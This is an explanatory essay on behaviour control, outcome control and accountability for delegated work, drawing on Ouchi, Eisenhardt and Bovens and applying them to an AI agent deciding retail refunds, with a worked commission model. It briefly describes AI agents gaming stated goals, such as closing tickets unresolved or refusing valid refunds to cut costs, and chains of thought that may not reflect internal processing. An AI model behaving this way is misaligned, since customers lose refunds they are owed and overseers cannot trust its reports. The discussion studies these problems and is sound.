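# Behaviour control and outcome control for AI systems, and what responsibility for an opaque system can rest on

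## Delegated work, control and accountability

Behaviour control and outcome control are two ways of directing delegated work. Under behaviour control, the party that delegates the work prescribes the steps and checks that the other party follows them. Under outcome control, it specifies the result it wants and measures the result it gets, without prescribing the steps. In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi set out when each is possible, calling the second "output control". Kathleen Eisenhardt combined his account with the economics of delegation in 1985. Both had human workers in mind. Organisations now also delegate work to AI systems whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, which raises the question of who can take responsibility for that work, and on what grounds.

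An online retailer might let an AI agent, a software system that acts through other software, decide its customers' refund claims. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the retailer's refund policy and perhaps asks for a photograph. Then it approves the claim, refuses it or passes it to an employee. The agent handles thousands of claims this way, and no employee looks at most of them.

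The retailer could check whether the AI agent took each step correctly, by opening the right order, applying the right policy clause and asking for evidence where the policy requires it. It could instead check the results by counting wrong payments, wrong refusals and complaints. Or it could try to check the computation inside the model to find out what led to a payment for one kettle and a refusal for another. Nobody attempts this with a human clerk, but a manager can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, and has a lifetime's practice in judging the answer.

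Steps that look sound can still end in a bad result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks in simulated businesses, including requests to change or refund part of an order. For these requests, they list the steps the AI agent should take, which are to find the right order and item, verify that the item is eligible, ask for any missing confirmation and update only the relevant record. They separately list the required end state, which is a correct order, a recorded refund and no change to anyone else's records. The score depends on the end state, so the agent can take any valid route. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5 per cent of single attempts. It succeeded in all twenty attempts on 47.5 per cent of the tasks, and in only a little over a third of attempts on the rest. Across the models, many failed attempts ended after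 valid actions and without an error, so a retailer that watched only for error messages would have missed them. The simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their minds, and real customers may well be harder to serve.

Some developers advise against letting a model pay anyone directly. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), written for the AI developer Anthropic, recommends that the model only propose a refund, and that a person or a fixed policy approve it before ordinary software carries it out. This protects the retailer's money, but the model may still make the decision. If the policy approves every proposed refund under 50 euros, for example, the model's proposal settles those claims.

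### Why delegation creates a problem of control

Economists call the party who delegates the principal and the party who acts the agent. Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989) says problems arise between them when their goals conflict and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. Either condition alone is manageable, because a retailer doesn't need to watch a clerk who shares its goals, and need not worry much about the goals of a clerk it can easily watch. Eisenhardt gives the example of a research scientist who pursues a private project on company time, in work so complex that management cannot tell.

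*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this reasoning also applies to software, with one change. An AI agent has no interests of its own, so it does not shirk or pursue private projects, but two other problems arise. The principal cannot write down everything it wants, and the AI agent optimises whatever the principal did write. An AI agent told to resolve tickets quickly, for example, closes them unresolved. In the refund case, an instruction to keep costs down might lead the AI agent to refuse valid claims. The AI agent also takes in information that the principal never sees and might have rejected, such as the text on a vendor's page.

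The argument doesn't need the strong claim that an AI agent has "no interests of its own". Training may leave a model with tendencies that its developer never intended. In the retailer's case, the argument requires only that the AI agent pursues something other than what the retailer wants, whatever we call the difference.

The principal's levers change more than the problem does. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a wealth manager who acts for a client and in turn delegates to an AI system. Incentives bind the manager; only the specification governs the system. The retailer's head of customer service stands in the same position between her employer and the AI agent. She has a salary and a job to lose. The AI agent has neither, and what remains is to instruct it differently, restrict it, have it retrained or switch it off. (Customers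 have begun to delegate as well. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes shoppers whose own AI agents handle their returns, so a claim may have a principal on each side and software in between.)

### Two senses of control

Grote, Parker and Crowston's *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how organisations can reduce the risks of AI, uses "control" in two senses. In psychology, control consists of influence, transparency and predictability. A person who has it understands what is happening and can influence it in ways she can predict, which lets her reach the results she wants. In organisation studies, control means constraining what others do so that their conduct serves the organisation's goals. Behaviour control and outcome control belong to this organisational sense. When Grote and colleagues discuss control over AI systems, they mainly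 mean control in the psychological sense.

A retailer can constrain an AI agent firmly without being able to predict its decisions. Suppose it caps refunds at 50 euros and blocks any payment to an account other than the one that paid for the order. It may still have no idea which of tomorrow's claims the agent will refuse. Grote and colleagues describe a similar real case. Google reportedly stopped its image-recognition software from classifying Black people as gorillas by blocking the gorilla category altogether. This removed the offensive output but didn't show whether anyone understood the fault. It remained unclear whether Google's engineers could not find a fuller repair, lacked the resources for one, or had some other reason for not making one.

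Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, separate the two ideas further. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that writers on "loss of control" to AI usually mean a failure to constrain the AI. On their definition, people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A retailer whose complaints desk corrects every wrong refusal within a day would then be in control of its refunds, even if its AI agent were erratic. This argument has some merit, but it depends on the retailer hearing about the wrong refusals, and some customers give up without complaining.

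Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" more narrowly, only for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use. They class review after the event as "oversight", which would include an audit of last month's refunds. In the organisational literature, the same audit can serve as outcome control, because the retailer's measurements this month shape its instructions for the next.

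### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Grote and colleagues take their definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend what it has done to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and a bad judgement can lead to consequences such as a fine, a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. Consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens insists that they be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

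The definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. A retailer that publishes its refund statistics is transparent, but publication alone does not give anyone the task of examining the figures or oblige the retailer to answer to anyone. A spending cap is a form of control because it directs conduct, but it does not require an explanation. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, which works through explanation after the fact, although an actor who expects awkward questions will often change course beforehand. The forum does not have to be the principal, since a court can hear a customer's claim against a retailer without having delegated anything to the retailer.

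Bovens's actors are individuals and organisations. An AI agent that refuses a refund can explain its decision on request, sometimes well, but it has no money to pay a fine and no post to lose. Grote and colleagues assume that, by present legal standards and for the foreseeable future, humans must answer for what AI systems do. The executives interviewed for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* seem to agree. Their common view was that a company that removes a manual approval must still explain and support the result. Four executives are a small sample, but they have little obvious reason to overstate their own duties.

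If humans are responsible, it can still be hard to tell which ones. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account. AI adds contributors from outside the organisation. Grote and colleagues mention data providers, companies that sell access to models, and intermediaries who translate a system's outputs for its users.

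Accountability differs from both legal liability and moral responsibility. Suppose the AI agent refuses the claim for the broken kettle although the policy plainly covers it. Legal liability is about who must pay or bear a penalty under the law, and the retailer may owe the customer money even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The head of customer service may be accountable to her board for the refusal, meaning that she has to explain it. Whether she deserves blame is a question of moral responsibility, and depends on what she knew and what she could have done. She probably does if she had seen twenty such refusals and let the AI agent carry on, but perhaps nobody does if this was the first after months of careful testing.

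Bovens relies on a similar distinction when he objects to holding every member of an organisation personally accountable for the conduct of the whole. This method is quick, but in the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would have treated a statistician who merely processed data the same as a director who ordered secret accounts. "Responsibility" without an adjective is the wider idea that an act or result properly belongs to someone. Some of the confusion between responsibility and accountability arises because, as Bovens notes, languages including French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no separate words for them.

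### What a large model is

The AI agent in the example runs on a large language model, which consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to write a rule about kettles. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Further training then strengthens the kinds of answer and action that the developer wants.

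In use, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers and, through many layers of arithmetic, calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Everything between input and output is the model's internal processing. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before the answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it may not reflect the internal processing that produced it.

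To do anything beyond writing, the model needs tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes AI agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to look up an order, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text. The model continues this way until the task is finished. The guide contrasts this with a "workflow", in which programmers set the sequence of steps in advance. A retailer could handle refunds either way, but it prescribes far more of the steps in a workflow. In both cases it can log the system's visible conduct, which consists of the messages, the tool calls and the changes to the retailer's records. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly describes a principal who sees an AI agent through its traces and has no direct access to its internal condition.

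Such a system usually involves two organisations. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, here the retailer, puts it to use by writing the instructions, supplying the refund policy, connecting the tools and setting the limits. A retailer that rents access to a model normally never sees its weights. The developer can see them, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a principal who could observe a model's internal states could not reliably infer from them what the AI agent intends. Researchers can inspect models in part, but not well enough to trace a refund decision from start to finish.

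### The question of responsibility

It seems unfair to hold people to account for what they cannot control, a rule known as the controllability principle. Nobody controls the processing inside the model that led to the refusal of the kettle claim, so it seems that nobody can fairly answer for the refusal. The customer's loss would then fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The argument moves rather quickly from the processing to the refusal. The retailer had no say over the processing, but it wrote the policy, chose the AI agent, and could have sent doubtful claims to an employee or had someone reread a sample of refusals. Whether this counts as control depends on what "control" means, since a retailer can constrain a system that it doesn't understand and can't predict. The kind of responsibility also matters. Even if a lack of control excuses the head of customer service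 from blame, she might still have a duty to explain, and the retailer might still have a duty to pay.

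## Ouchi's distinction between controlling behaviour and controlling outputs

The retailer's control over its refunds depends partly on what it can check. Ouchi's account of human workers also covers the case where a manager can check neither the steps nor the results.

### Thompson's propositions and the study of 1975

The idea that organisations fit their checks to their knowledge is older than Ouchi. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the propositions in the sociologist's 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. According to one of them, people who assess an organisation prefer an efficiency test, which checks whether a result was achieved at the lowest cost. If they can't apply one, they use an instrumental test, which checks only whether the result was achieved. Their last resort is a social test, which relies on the opinion of people who matter to the organisation.

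Thompson also considered how an organisation assesses its units when it knows it doesn't fully understand which actions cause which effects. If it coordinates the units through rules, it checks whether each unit kept to the rules. If it coordinates them through schedules, it checks whether each filled its quota. If the units adjust to one another as they go, it relies on how much confidence each unit has from the others.

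These look like early versions of behaviour control, outcome control and what Ouchi would call clan control, but Thompson's rules have a different purpose. For Ouchi, checking that people follow the rules is useful because someone knows that following them leads to success. Thompson's organisation checks this without that knowledge. Its rules coordinate its units, and a unit can follow them all and still do its own work badly.

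Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy to see how behaviour control, which they tied to personal surveillance, was related to output control. They found that the two were independent, so neither was a substitute for the other. Managers who relied more on output figures did not tend to watch their staff any less.

The two modes also seemed to have different causes. Managers controlled behaviour when they knew which actions would produce the intended results and could therefore give proper instructions. They controlled outputs when they needed legitimate evidence of performance. The second finding fits poorly with the idea that organisations measure results wherever results are easy to measure. A manager who has to answer to a board for the work of thirty people will want figures, whether or not they measure what matters. In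 Bovens's terms, she is an actor preparing to account to a forum. The study examined why managers used each mode and did not assess whether either mode worked.

### Why 22 people could buy what 1,400 people stored

Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) begins with a puzzle from a company he had worked with for two years. In its parts distribution division, a purchasing department of 22 employees, 3 of them managers, bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehousing operation, which stored the items and filled customers' orders, had about 1,400 employees, about 150 of them managers. Judging the price and quality of so many items seems harder than fetching them from a shelf, so Ouchi asked why purchasing needed so few people.

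A warehouse foreman oversees pickers, who collect the items for an order, and packers, who check and pack them. He watches them work, asks why someone is doing a job that way, moves people to other jobs and occasionally confronts a troublemaker. At the end of the day he compares his impressions with a record of each worker's output. Written rules set the limits of his authority, and everyone knows them by heart.

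A purchasing officer sends a description of an item to three or four manufacturers and asks each for a price. She chooses one based on the prices and what she knows about the manufacturers' honesty and past performance. She doesn't have to find out whether their methods are efficient, because a wasteful manufacturer will tend to quote a higher price and lose the order. Her supervisor can likewise check her decisions against the simple standard of lowest cost, without following how she reached them.

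Ouchi explains the saving by the difference between a price and a rule. A price already contains a comparison, since buyers and sellers have weighed the item against the alternatives. To apply a rule, such as a budget or a cost standard, a manager must spend time observing the work, putting a value on it and comparing that value with the rule.

The warehouse could not simply copy the purchasing department. Ouchi imagines a manager who tries to replace the warehouse's hierarchy by putting a price on every task, but ends up rebuilding it. Many of the tasks are partly unique, so they have no market price. The manager also needs to know when a worker has completed a task properly, and he can't sample the work as easily as a buyer samples a delivery. He therefore writes performance standards and appoints supervisors to apply them. Where several people share a job, a supervisor has to judge what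 each contributed. When a task becomes urgent, the manager finds it easier to let a supervisor send workers than to raise the price by just the right amount to attract enough of them.

The headcounts are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the warehouse staff do the picking and packing rather than control it. Purchasing has more managers for its size, roughly one for every six other employees, against one for every eight in the warehouse. The division saves on supervising the 3,000 manufacturers, who presumably have their own foremen. It pays for that supervision through the price but doesn't have to organise it. This works only while manufacturers compete. Ouchi notes that where only one or two could make a part, the division had to evaluate the contract in more detail and watch its own purchasing officers more closely.

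### The four cases

Without competitive bids, a manager must measure something herself to control work. Ouchi argues that she can measure essentially only two things, employees' behaviour and its results. Whether she can usefully measure either depends on two conditions. The first is task programmability, meaning how far anyone knows in advance which steps lead to success. (The term is Eisenhardt's; Ouchi wrote of "knowledge of the transformation process".) The second is outcome measurability, meaning how well, how soon and how cheaply someone can measure the result that matters. Ouchi combines the two conditions in a four-cell table and gives an example for each cell.

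A tin-can plant is the example of high programmability and low measurability. The manager understands the process perfectly, so she can use behaviour control, which only requires someone to watch the workers and machines. If every step goes as it should, she knows the cans are good without inspecting them. The example illustrates the logic well but is an odd choice for low measurability, since a can is easy to inspect. Sterilising surgical instruments fits better. Nobody can see whether a scalpel is sterile, and handling it to find out may contaminate it, but hospitals know what temperature and time will kill the microbes, so they rely on the steriliser's readings.

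A high-fashion women's boutique has the opposite combination. Ouchi says we can't understand what makes a dress buyer successful, so nobody could write rules that would guarantee good choices. But the results are easy to measure. A superior can see how far each buyer's leftover dresses had to be marked down, how quickly the stock sold, and what volume and profit margin each buyer achieved. Ouchi expects the superior to monitor these figures and order corrections to the buyer's decisions, which is harder than he makes it sound. A superior can tell from the figures that a buyer is doing badly, but if she doesn't know what makes a buyer successful, she may not know what to correct, though she can still replace the buyer.

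According to Ouchi, the Apollo moon programme met both conditions. Engineers could specify every step needed to take a manned capsule to the moon and back, and the result was unambiguous because the capsule either returned or didn't. The programme could therefore have used either kind of control. Ouchi says that an organisation with this choice will take the cheaper option. Outcome control at first seems cheaper, since checking whether a capsule has come back costs almost nothing.

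The cost that decided the matter was the cost of a failure. Outcome control corrects work after a bad result, so whoever uses it must be able to afford some bad results. A boutique can survive a season of unsold dresses and buy differently next year. The Apollo programme could not afford to lose a crew in order to learn that a step had gone wrong, and so it had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step. (Eisenhardt later brought cost and risk into the theory itself.)

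Monitoring the steps also lets people intervene before the outcome is settled. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the controllers saw the readings change and worked out with the crew how to return to Earth. They had to improvise much of the procedure, which suggests that Ouchi overstated how completely the steps had been specified in advance.

The last case, a research laboratory in a very large corporation, is low on both conditions. Nobody can write rules that lead to scientific breakthroughs. The company can eventually measure a discovery's success, but people may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to appreciate an obscure one. A manager who rewarded this year's results might well discourage the scientist whose work would have mattered most. Ouchi concludes that the company has no "rational" form of control left. It selects a few people whose long education has taught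 them to value good science, and it maintains the profession's ceremonies, such as hard questioning in seminars, attendance at conferences and publication in journals.

Behaviour control requires both knowledge of the right steps and some way of observing whether people take them, and the table covers only the first. In all four cases Ouchi assumes that a manager who knows the right steps can also see whether people take them. A factory manager can, but a nurse on a home visit may be following a thoroughly understood medical procedure with no supervisor there to watch.

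### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

In the same paper, Ouchi describes three mechanisms for getting people with partly different goals to cooperate, a scheme that is easy to confuse with the table. A market relies on prices and on a shared expectation that everyone will punish a cheat. A bureaucracy relies on rules, and its employees must also accept that a superior has the right to direct and check their work. A clan relies on traditions and requires wide agreement on values and beliefs as well.

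In a later article, *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) based the choice among the three on how far people's goals diverge and how hard it is to judge each person's contribution. Markets are efficient when goals diverge but contributions are clear, clans when contributions are unclear but people want the same thing, and bureaucracies when both problems are moderately serious. Ouchi gives the example of a steel mill whose 10,000 workers could in theory trade with one another as independent businesses. The mill employs them all instead, because steelmaking is so integrated that nobody could easily work out the value of one worker's contribution.

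The table describes what a manager can measure, while the scheme of markets, bureaucracies and clans describes the arrangement in which she uses the measurement. Ouchi says that a bureaucracy's rules may concern either the process or the standard of output, so output control is not confined to markets. The warehouse foreman applies both kinds of rule when he watches his packers and then checks the day's record. The boutique uses output control but is run as a bureaucracy, because a superior reads the buyers' figures and has the authority to order changes.

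A sales target counts as a rule, even though it is a number and resembles a price, because someone with authority has to enforce it. A price works through each party's self-interest. Ouchi expected bureaucracy to remain the most common of the three control mechanisms because its requirements are modest, and he compared it to a catfish, which is ugly and clumsy but can live almost anywhere.

### What clan control requires

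Clan control relies on selection, training and shared values to guide work when a manager can measure neither the steps nor the results. It appears in both of Ouchi's schemes. His examples include hospitals, where teams share ambiguous work, so even a determined auditor could hardly establish what each person contributed. Doctors and nurses therefore learn both skills and values during a long period of training before they practise, and their certification covers integrity as well as competence.

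Even the warehouse uses some clan control. A foreman's work is subtler than a picker's and harder to supervise. If the warehouse manager promotes only people who are deeply committed to the firm's objectives, he can spend less time checking on them. In Ouchi's account, an organisation can either pay to search for people who already have the right skills and values, or take people who fit less well and pay to train, monitor and correct them. Close surveillance also offends people's sense of autonomy. They may then do only what they are told, and need even more supervision.

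Ouchi describes Japanese firms that hired inexperienced workers and taught them to treat the company's goals as their own. The firms based pay on length of service and number of dependants, which are both easy to find out, so the firms didn't need to measure each worker's performance to set pay.

Clan control requires stable membership, because people acquire values more slowly than skills. It works poorly when turnover is high or the group is very mixed. Ouchi's clearest example is the revolving-credit societies of Chinese and Japanese Americans, the *hui* and the *tanomoshi*. These societies knew so much about their borrowers that they could make loans far too risky for a bank, and they did not even state the interest rate. They also restricted membership by birth, which few employers could do.

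Without strong commitment, a clan can also drift a long way off course before anyone corrects it, because its members judge one another subtly and over long periods. People who join an organisation because they already share its values lose nothing, but Ouchi has a moral worry about an employer pressing its values on a middle-aged employee who has few other jobs to go to.

Ouchi argues that people who want to cooperate must either trust one another or monitor one another closely. The harder their performance is to judge, the more closely their goals must agree. But an organisation may struggle to tell whether someone shares its goals. In the laboratory, the ceremonies reward people who display attitudes likely to lead to success, and an ambitious scientist can learn to display these attitudes without holding them. Clan control requires the organisation to judge people's values instead of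 their work, and values may be no easier to observe.

Ouchi still thought clan control might be safer than relying on unreliable measurements. Near the end of the 1979 paper he considers organisations in which goals are unclear, units are only loosely connected and nobody can measure performance reliably. He warns that a control system based on measurement is likely to "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior" in such organisations, and that they will eventually decline. People who are judged on their values can approach the same problem in different ways, which is useful when nobody knows which way will work. Thompson had already observed that people with more work than they can handle are tempted to choose the tasks that improve their scores. Ouchi argues for his warning but offers no data. He also cautions eager young managers against assuming that a new workplace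 has no controls and installing some that interfere with informal ones already working quite well.

Selecting people before they start work is often called input control, a term for regulating what goes into the work. Kreutzer and Walter (2024), in their *Introduction* to a book on organisational control, list input, behaviour and outcome as three possible targets of control. In John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's research on procedural justice, "process control" means the say that parties to a dispute have over how their evidence and arguments are presented, which is different from behaviour control. Feedback control in engineering resembles outcome control in that a device such as a thermostat measures a result, compares it with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the difference, but a thermostat has no goals of its own that might conflict with the householder's.

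### Knowledge work

Research since 1979 gives Ouchi's general approach reasonable support. Kreutzer and Walter conducted a meta-analysis of 293 articles published between 1967 and 2022, covering 310 independent samples and 110,585 observations. They report broad support for the main claims of control theory. They also found that controls sometimes reinforce and sometimes replace one another, a more complicated relationship than the independence Ouchi and Maguire reported. Sitkin, Cardinal and Bijlsma-Frankema were more critical of the field in an earlier collection, *Organizational Control*. They argued that theoretical limitations had kept researchers from producing consistent findings or agreeing on how the key relationships work.

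Knowledge work is a difficult case for the table because it often resembles the research laboratory. For example, no list of steps reliably leads a lawyer to good advice on whether a company should settle a dispute. The result is also hard to judge, since a company that settles never learns how the trial would have gone. The table then leaves only clan control, which is roughly what law firms have traditionally relied on, through selective hiring and long apprenticeships.

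That solution fails for many people who now do such work. Kreutzer and Walter point out that remote, temporary and freelance workers have little opportunity to absorb an organisation's values, and that someone with several employers at once will feel little loyalty to any of them. Their work can be as hard to specify and measure as the laboratory's, but they lack the stable membership that a clan needs. Ouchi expected growth, turnover and specialisation to weaken shared goals, and greater interdependence to make individual performance harder to assess. He left open how organisations could then keep control.

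Part of the difficulty comes from treating a job as a single task. The lawyer's advice may be impossible to score, but a colleague can check whether she read the contract, met the filing deadline and cited cases that exist. These parts are programmable, and a firm can apply behaviour control to them while it relies on her training and judgement for the rest. Ouchi expected real organisations to mix their controls. But the firm may start to treat the checkable parts as the whole job, and reward a lawyer who never misses a deadline but gives poor advice.

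Employers can also now record far more of what people do. Kreutzer and Walter suggest that electronic monitoring might reduce the advantage workers have from knowing more about their own work than their managers do. They add that the amount of information grows faster than anyone's capacity to attend to it. A more basic limit is that a complete record of the documents the lawyer opened and the hours she spent on each would make her conduct much easier to observe, but wouldn't show the firm which steps lead to good advice.

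## Eisenhardt's link to agency theory

Ouchi treated what a manager can measure as a property of the task. Nobody knows what makes a dress buyer successful, but anyone can read her sales figures, so her superior judges her by them. In *Control*, Eisenhardt (1985) compared this account with agency theory, in which economists work out how a principal should pay an agent whose conduct is partly hidden. She thought each theory had something the other needed, so she combined them and tested the result against how shops in a Californian shopping centre paid their sales staff.

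### Information, risk and reward

Agency theory starts from the easy case in which the principal knows what the agent has done. A wage is then enough, because the principal can pay for the conduct itself. If the conduct is hidden, an agent on a fixed wage may shirk. The principal can respond by paying for information about the conduct, through closer supervision, budgets, cost accounts or another layer of managers, or by paying for results as a rough stand-in for the conduct.

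Eisenhardt treats information as something with a price, so she adds to Ouchi's question of whether a manager can measure behaviour the question of what measuring it would cost. A nurse on a home visit works unseen partly because her employer hasn't paid to observe her. The employer could send a second nurse or telephone the patient afterwards, and whether it should depends on the expense and on how much it would learn. Harris and Raviv (1979) argue that the quality of what a principal learns depends on the money spent on monitoring and on the technology available, so the best contract changes when the technology does.

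Paying for results moves risk onto the agent. A shop assistant may serve every customer well in a week when rain keeps most of them at home. If she works on commission, she loses income that a fixed wage would have protected. Her employer can usually bear such losses more easily because, as Eisenhardt explains in her 1989 review of agency theory, investors can spread their money over many firms, while employees can't divide their work among many jobs. An assistant who dislikes risk will want higher average pay before she accepts commission, and the difference is a cost of outcome control. Ouchi also saw that relying on results could be too risky, but in his Apollo example it was the principal who could not accept the risk of losing a crew.

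Agency theory also makes the reward explicit. Ouchi describes control mainly as measuring and evaluating work. Economists add the agent's reward for each measured result, such as a bonus when the return on investment passes a target, or a partnership for a lawyer whose work satisfies partners and clients. Eisenhardt calls the difference subtle, but it made her theory easier to test, because a researcher can record a shop's pay scheme far more easily than how its manager evaluates work.

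Eisenhardt illustrates the combined theory with a minicomputer maker whose plant managers must balance cost, quality, stock and customer service. By Ouchi's reasoning, head office can use behaviour control at a plant that makes one simple, mature product. If the process is new or complex but the output is easy to count, it can use outcome control. If morale and product quality matter as well as the number of units shipped, it has to rely on shared values. Agency theory adds the option of paying for better accounts, more frequent reports or more supervisors. Under agency theory, tying a manager's pay to output is also a problem where the process is unpredictable, as in making silicon chips, because the manager then carries a great deal of risk.

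### Where agency theory needs Ouchi

Economists' models usually assume that the agent would rather avoid effort. Ouchi saw that organisations differ in how far this is true, and that they can change it through selection and training. In her 1989 review, Eisenhardt translates clan control into the economists' terms as low goal conflict. Agents who share the principal's goals will pursue them whether or not anyone is watching. They don't need commission to motivate them, and a salary protects them from risk. This fits Ouchi's Japanese firms, which based pay on length of service. But the translation leaves out how people come to share goals, which was most of what Ouchi said about clans.

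Agency theory also lacked the idea of task programmability. Eisenhardt argues that an employer who knows the right steps knows what to look for, so behaviour is easy to check. This conflates knowing the right steps with seeing whether someone takes them. Supervisors and reports mostly help an employer see what someone does. She writes that, with enough measures, an organisation could evaluate behaviour even in the jobs that are hardest to observe. That may be true where observation is the only difficulty, but not where nobody knows the right steps. Economists avoid the problem by reducing conduct to "effort" and assuming that more effort always improves the result.

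Eisenhardt also treats programmability as partly the employer's choice. An employer can design a job so simple that a supervisor can easily see whether someone is doing it properly. It can instead leave the job complex and either pay for information about behaviour or reward a simple result such as revenue, in which case the staff bear more risk. It can also build a workforce that shares its goals, which takes a long time but reduces the need for measurement. Ouchi's table takes the task as given, whereas Eisenhardt's employer can change it to suit the control it prefers.

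### How much commission to pay

A small model makes the trade-off between motivation and risk exact. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, gives the usual starting point, in which the result is the agent's effort plus a random term. The principal sees only the result. The agent also knows her own effort, so she can infer the random term. The two can base a contract on the result because either could prove it in court. They couldn't do this with something both can see but neither can prove, such as how warmly a shop assistant greets customers. The random term can stand for luck or measurement error, so a rainy week and a faulty till have the same effect in the model. Poor outcome measurability, in Ouchi's sense, therefore enters partly as noise.

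Suppose the result x is the monthly profit on what a shop assistant sells. It equals her effort e plus noise with mean zero and variance s. The owner pays her a + b·x, where a is a fixed salary and b is her share of the profit, from 0 (a flat salary) to 1 (all the profit). Effort costs her the equivalent of c·e²/2 in money, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Her aversion to risk is r, and the owner doesn't mind risk.

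Because the assistant gets a share b of the noise, her pay has variance b²·s. Under the usual assumptions (normally distributed noise, and an aversion to risk that doesn't change with wealth), this is as bad for her as losing r·b²·s/2 of certain pay. The job is therefore worth this much to her:

a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s/2

She chooses the effort e that maximises this. More effort raises her pay at the rate b and her costs at the rate c·e, so she stops where the two rates are equal, at e = b/c. The salary a does not affect her effort, because she receives it whatever effort she makes.

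The owner can adjust the salary until she is just willing to take the job, and any surplus beyond that is his. He therefore chooses b to maximise the total surplus, which is the expected profit minus the costs of effort and risk:

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s/2

Replacing e with b/c turns this into:

b/c − b²/(2c) − r·s·b²/2

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to b is zero:

1/c − b/c − r·s·b = 0

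Multiplying by c gives 1 − b − r·c·s·b = 0, and solving for b gives the best share:

b = 1/(1 + r·c·s)

Substituting this into the surplus gives b/(2c). If the owner could observe effort, he would pay the assistant a fixed wage on condition that she put in the best level of effort. She would bear no risk, so the surplus would be e − c·e²/2. This is largest when e = 1/c, where it equals 1/(2c).

In this example, c = 1, r = 2, and money is in thousands of dollars. The table compares a shop with fairly steady sales, one with volatile sales, and one whose owner can observe effort.

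| | Effort observed | Steady sales (s = 0.5) | Volatile sales (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's share, b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effort, and so expected profit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Cost of risk | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Total surplus | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Most the owner would pay to observe effort | – | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The last row shows how much Eisenhardt's information is worth to the owner, who would pay up to 250 dollars a month to observe effort in the steady shop and up to 400 in the volatile one. Observing effort is worth more in the volatile shop because noise makes commission less effective. If supervision that revealed effort perfectly cost 300 dollars a month, it would be worth buying only in the volatile shop.

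An owner who used the steady shop's 50 per cent share in the volatile shop would lose money. The assistant would work harder, but the risk alone would cost 0.5, as much as the expected profit, and the surplus would fall to −0.125. If the assistant didn't mind risk, the best share would be 100 per cent however volatile the sales. She would keep everything she brought in and pay the owner a fixed fee, much as a franchisee does, and the owner would gain nothing by watching her.

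The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the result. Such a contract isn't always the best possible one, but it is simple and harder to game than a quota bonus, which gives a sales assistant no reason to serve another customer once she has reached the quota. Because the model has only one task, it can't show how paying for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. It also assumes that the agent dislikes both effort and risk, which is doubtful for an AI agent.

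### The test in 54 shops

Eisenhardt tested four hypotheses about when employers use behaviour control. She expected it to be more likely when:

- the task is more programmable
- the employer measures behaviour more
- outcomes cost more to measure
- outcomes are more uncertain.

Eisenhardt counted a salary or hourly wage as behaviour control, and any pay that depended partly on personal results, usually sales, as outcome control.

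She approached all 95 speciality shops in a suburban shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area and received usable answers from 54. They sold goods ranging from cheese to cameras and had about eight employees on average. Retailing suited her study because it is competitive, so she expected shops' practices to be close to what an efficiency theory recommends. Staff turnover was high and hiring was not very selective, so she could also leave out clan control.

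She measured programmability by how much service the job involved, reasoning that service varies with the customer and is hard to monitor. Managers and sales staff reported how much help customers received, how much effort customers put into buying, how many minutes a salesperson spent with each customer, and how long the job took to learn. For behaviour measurement, she used the shop's floor area, number of employees and number of salespeople per supervisor, which all affect how easily a manager can watch people. For the cost of measuring outcomes, she used the size of the chain and whether it was privately owned, because small firms find commission burdensome to administer.

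Uncertainty was harder to measure because managers could describe it only vaguely, so Eisenhardt used the number of competitors and the rate of business failures in each line of trade. The managers' vagueness is a slight problem for a theory in which employers weigh risk when they set pay, though competition could favour sensible pay schemes even if no manager understood why they work.

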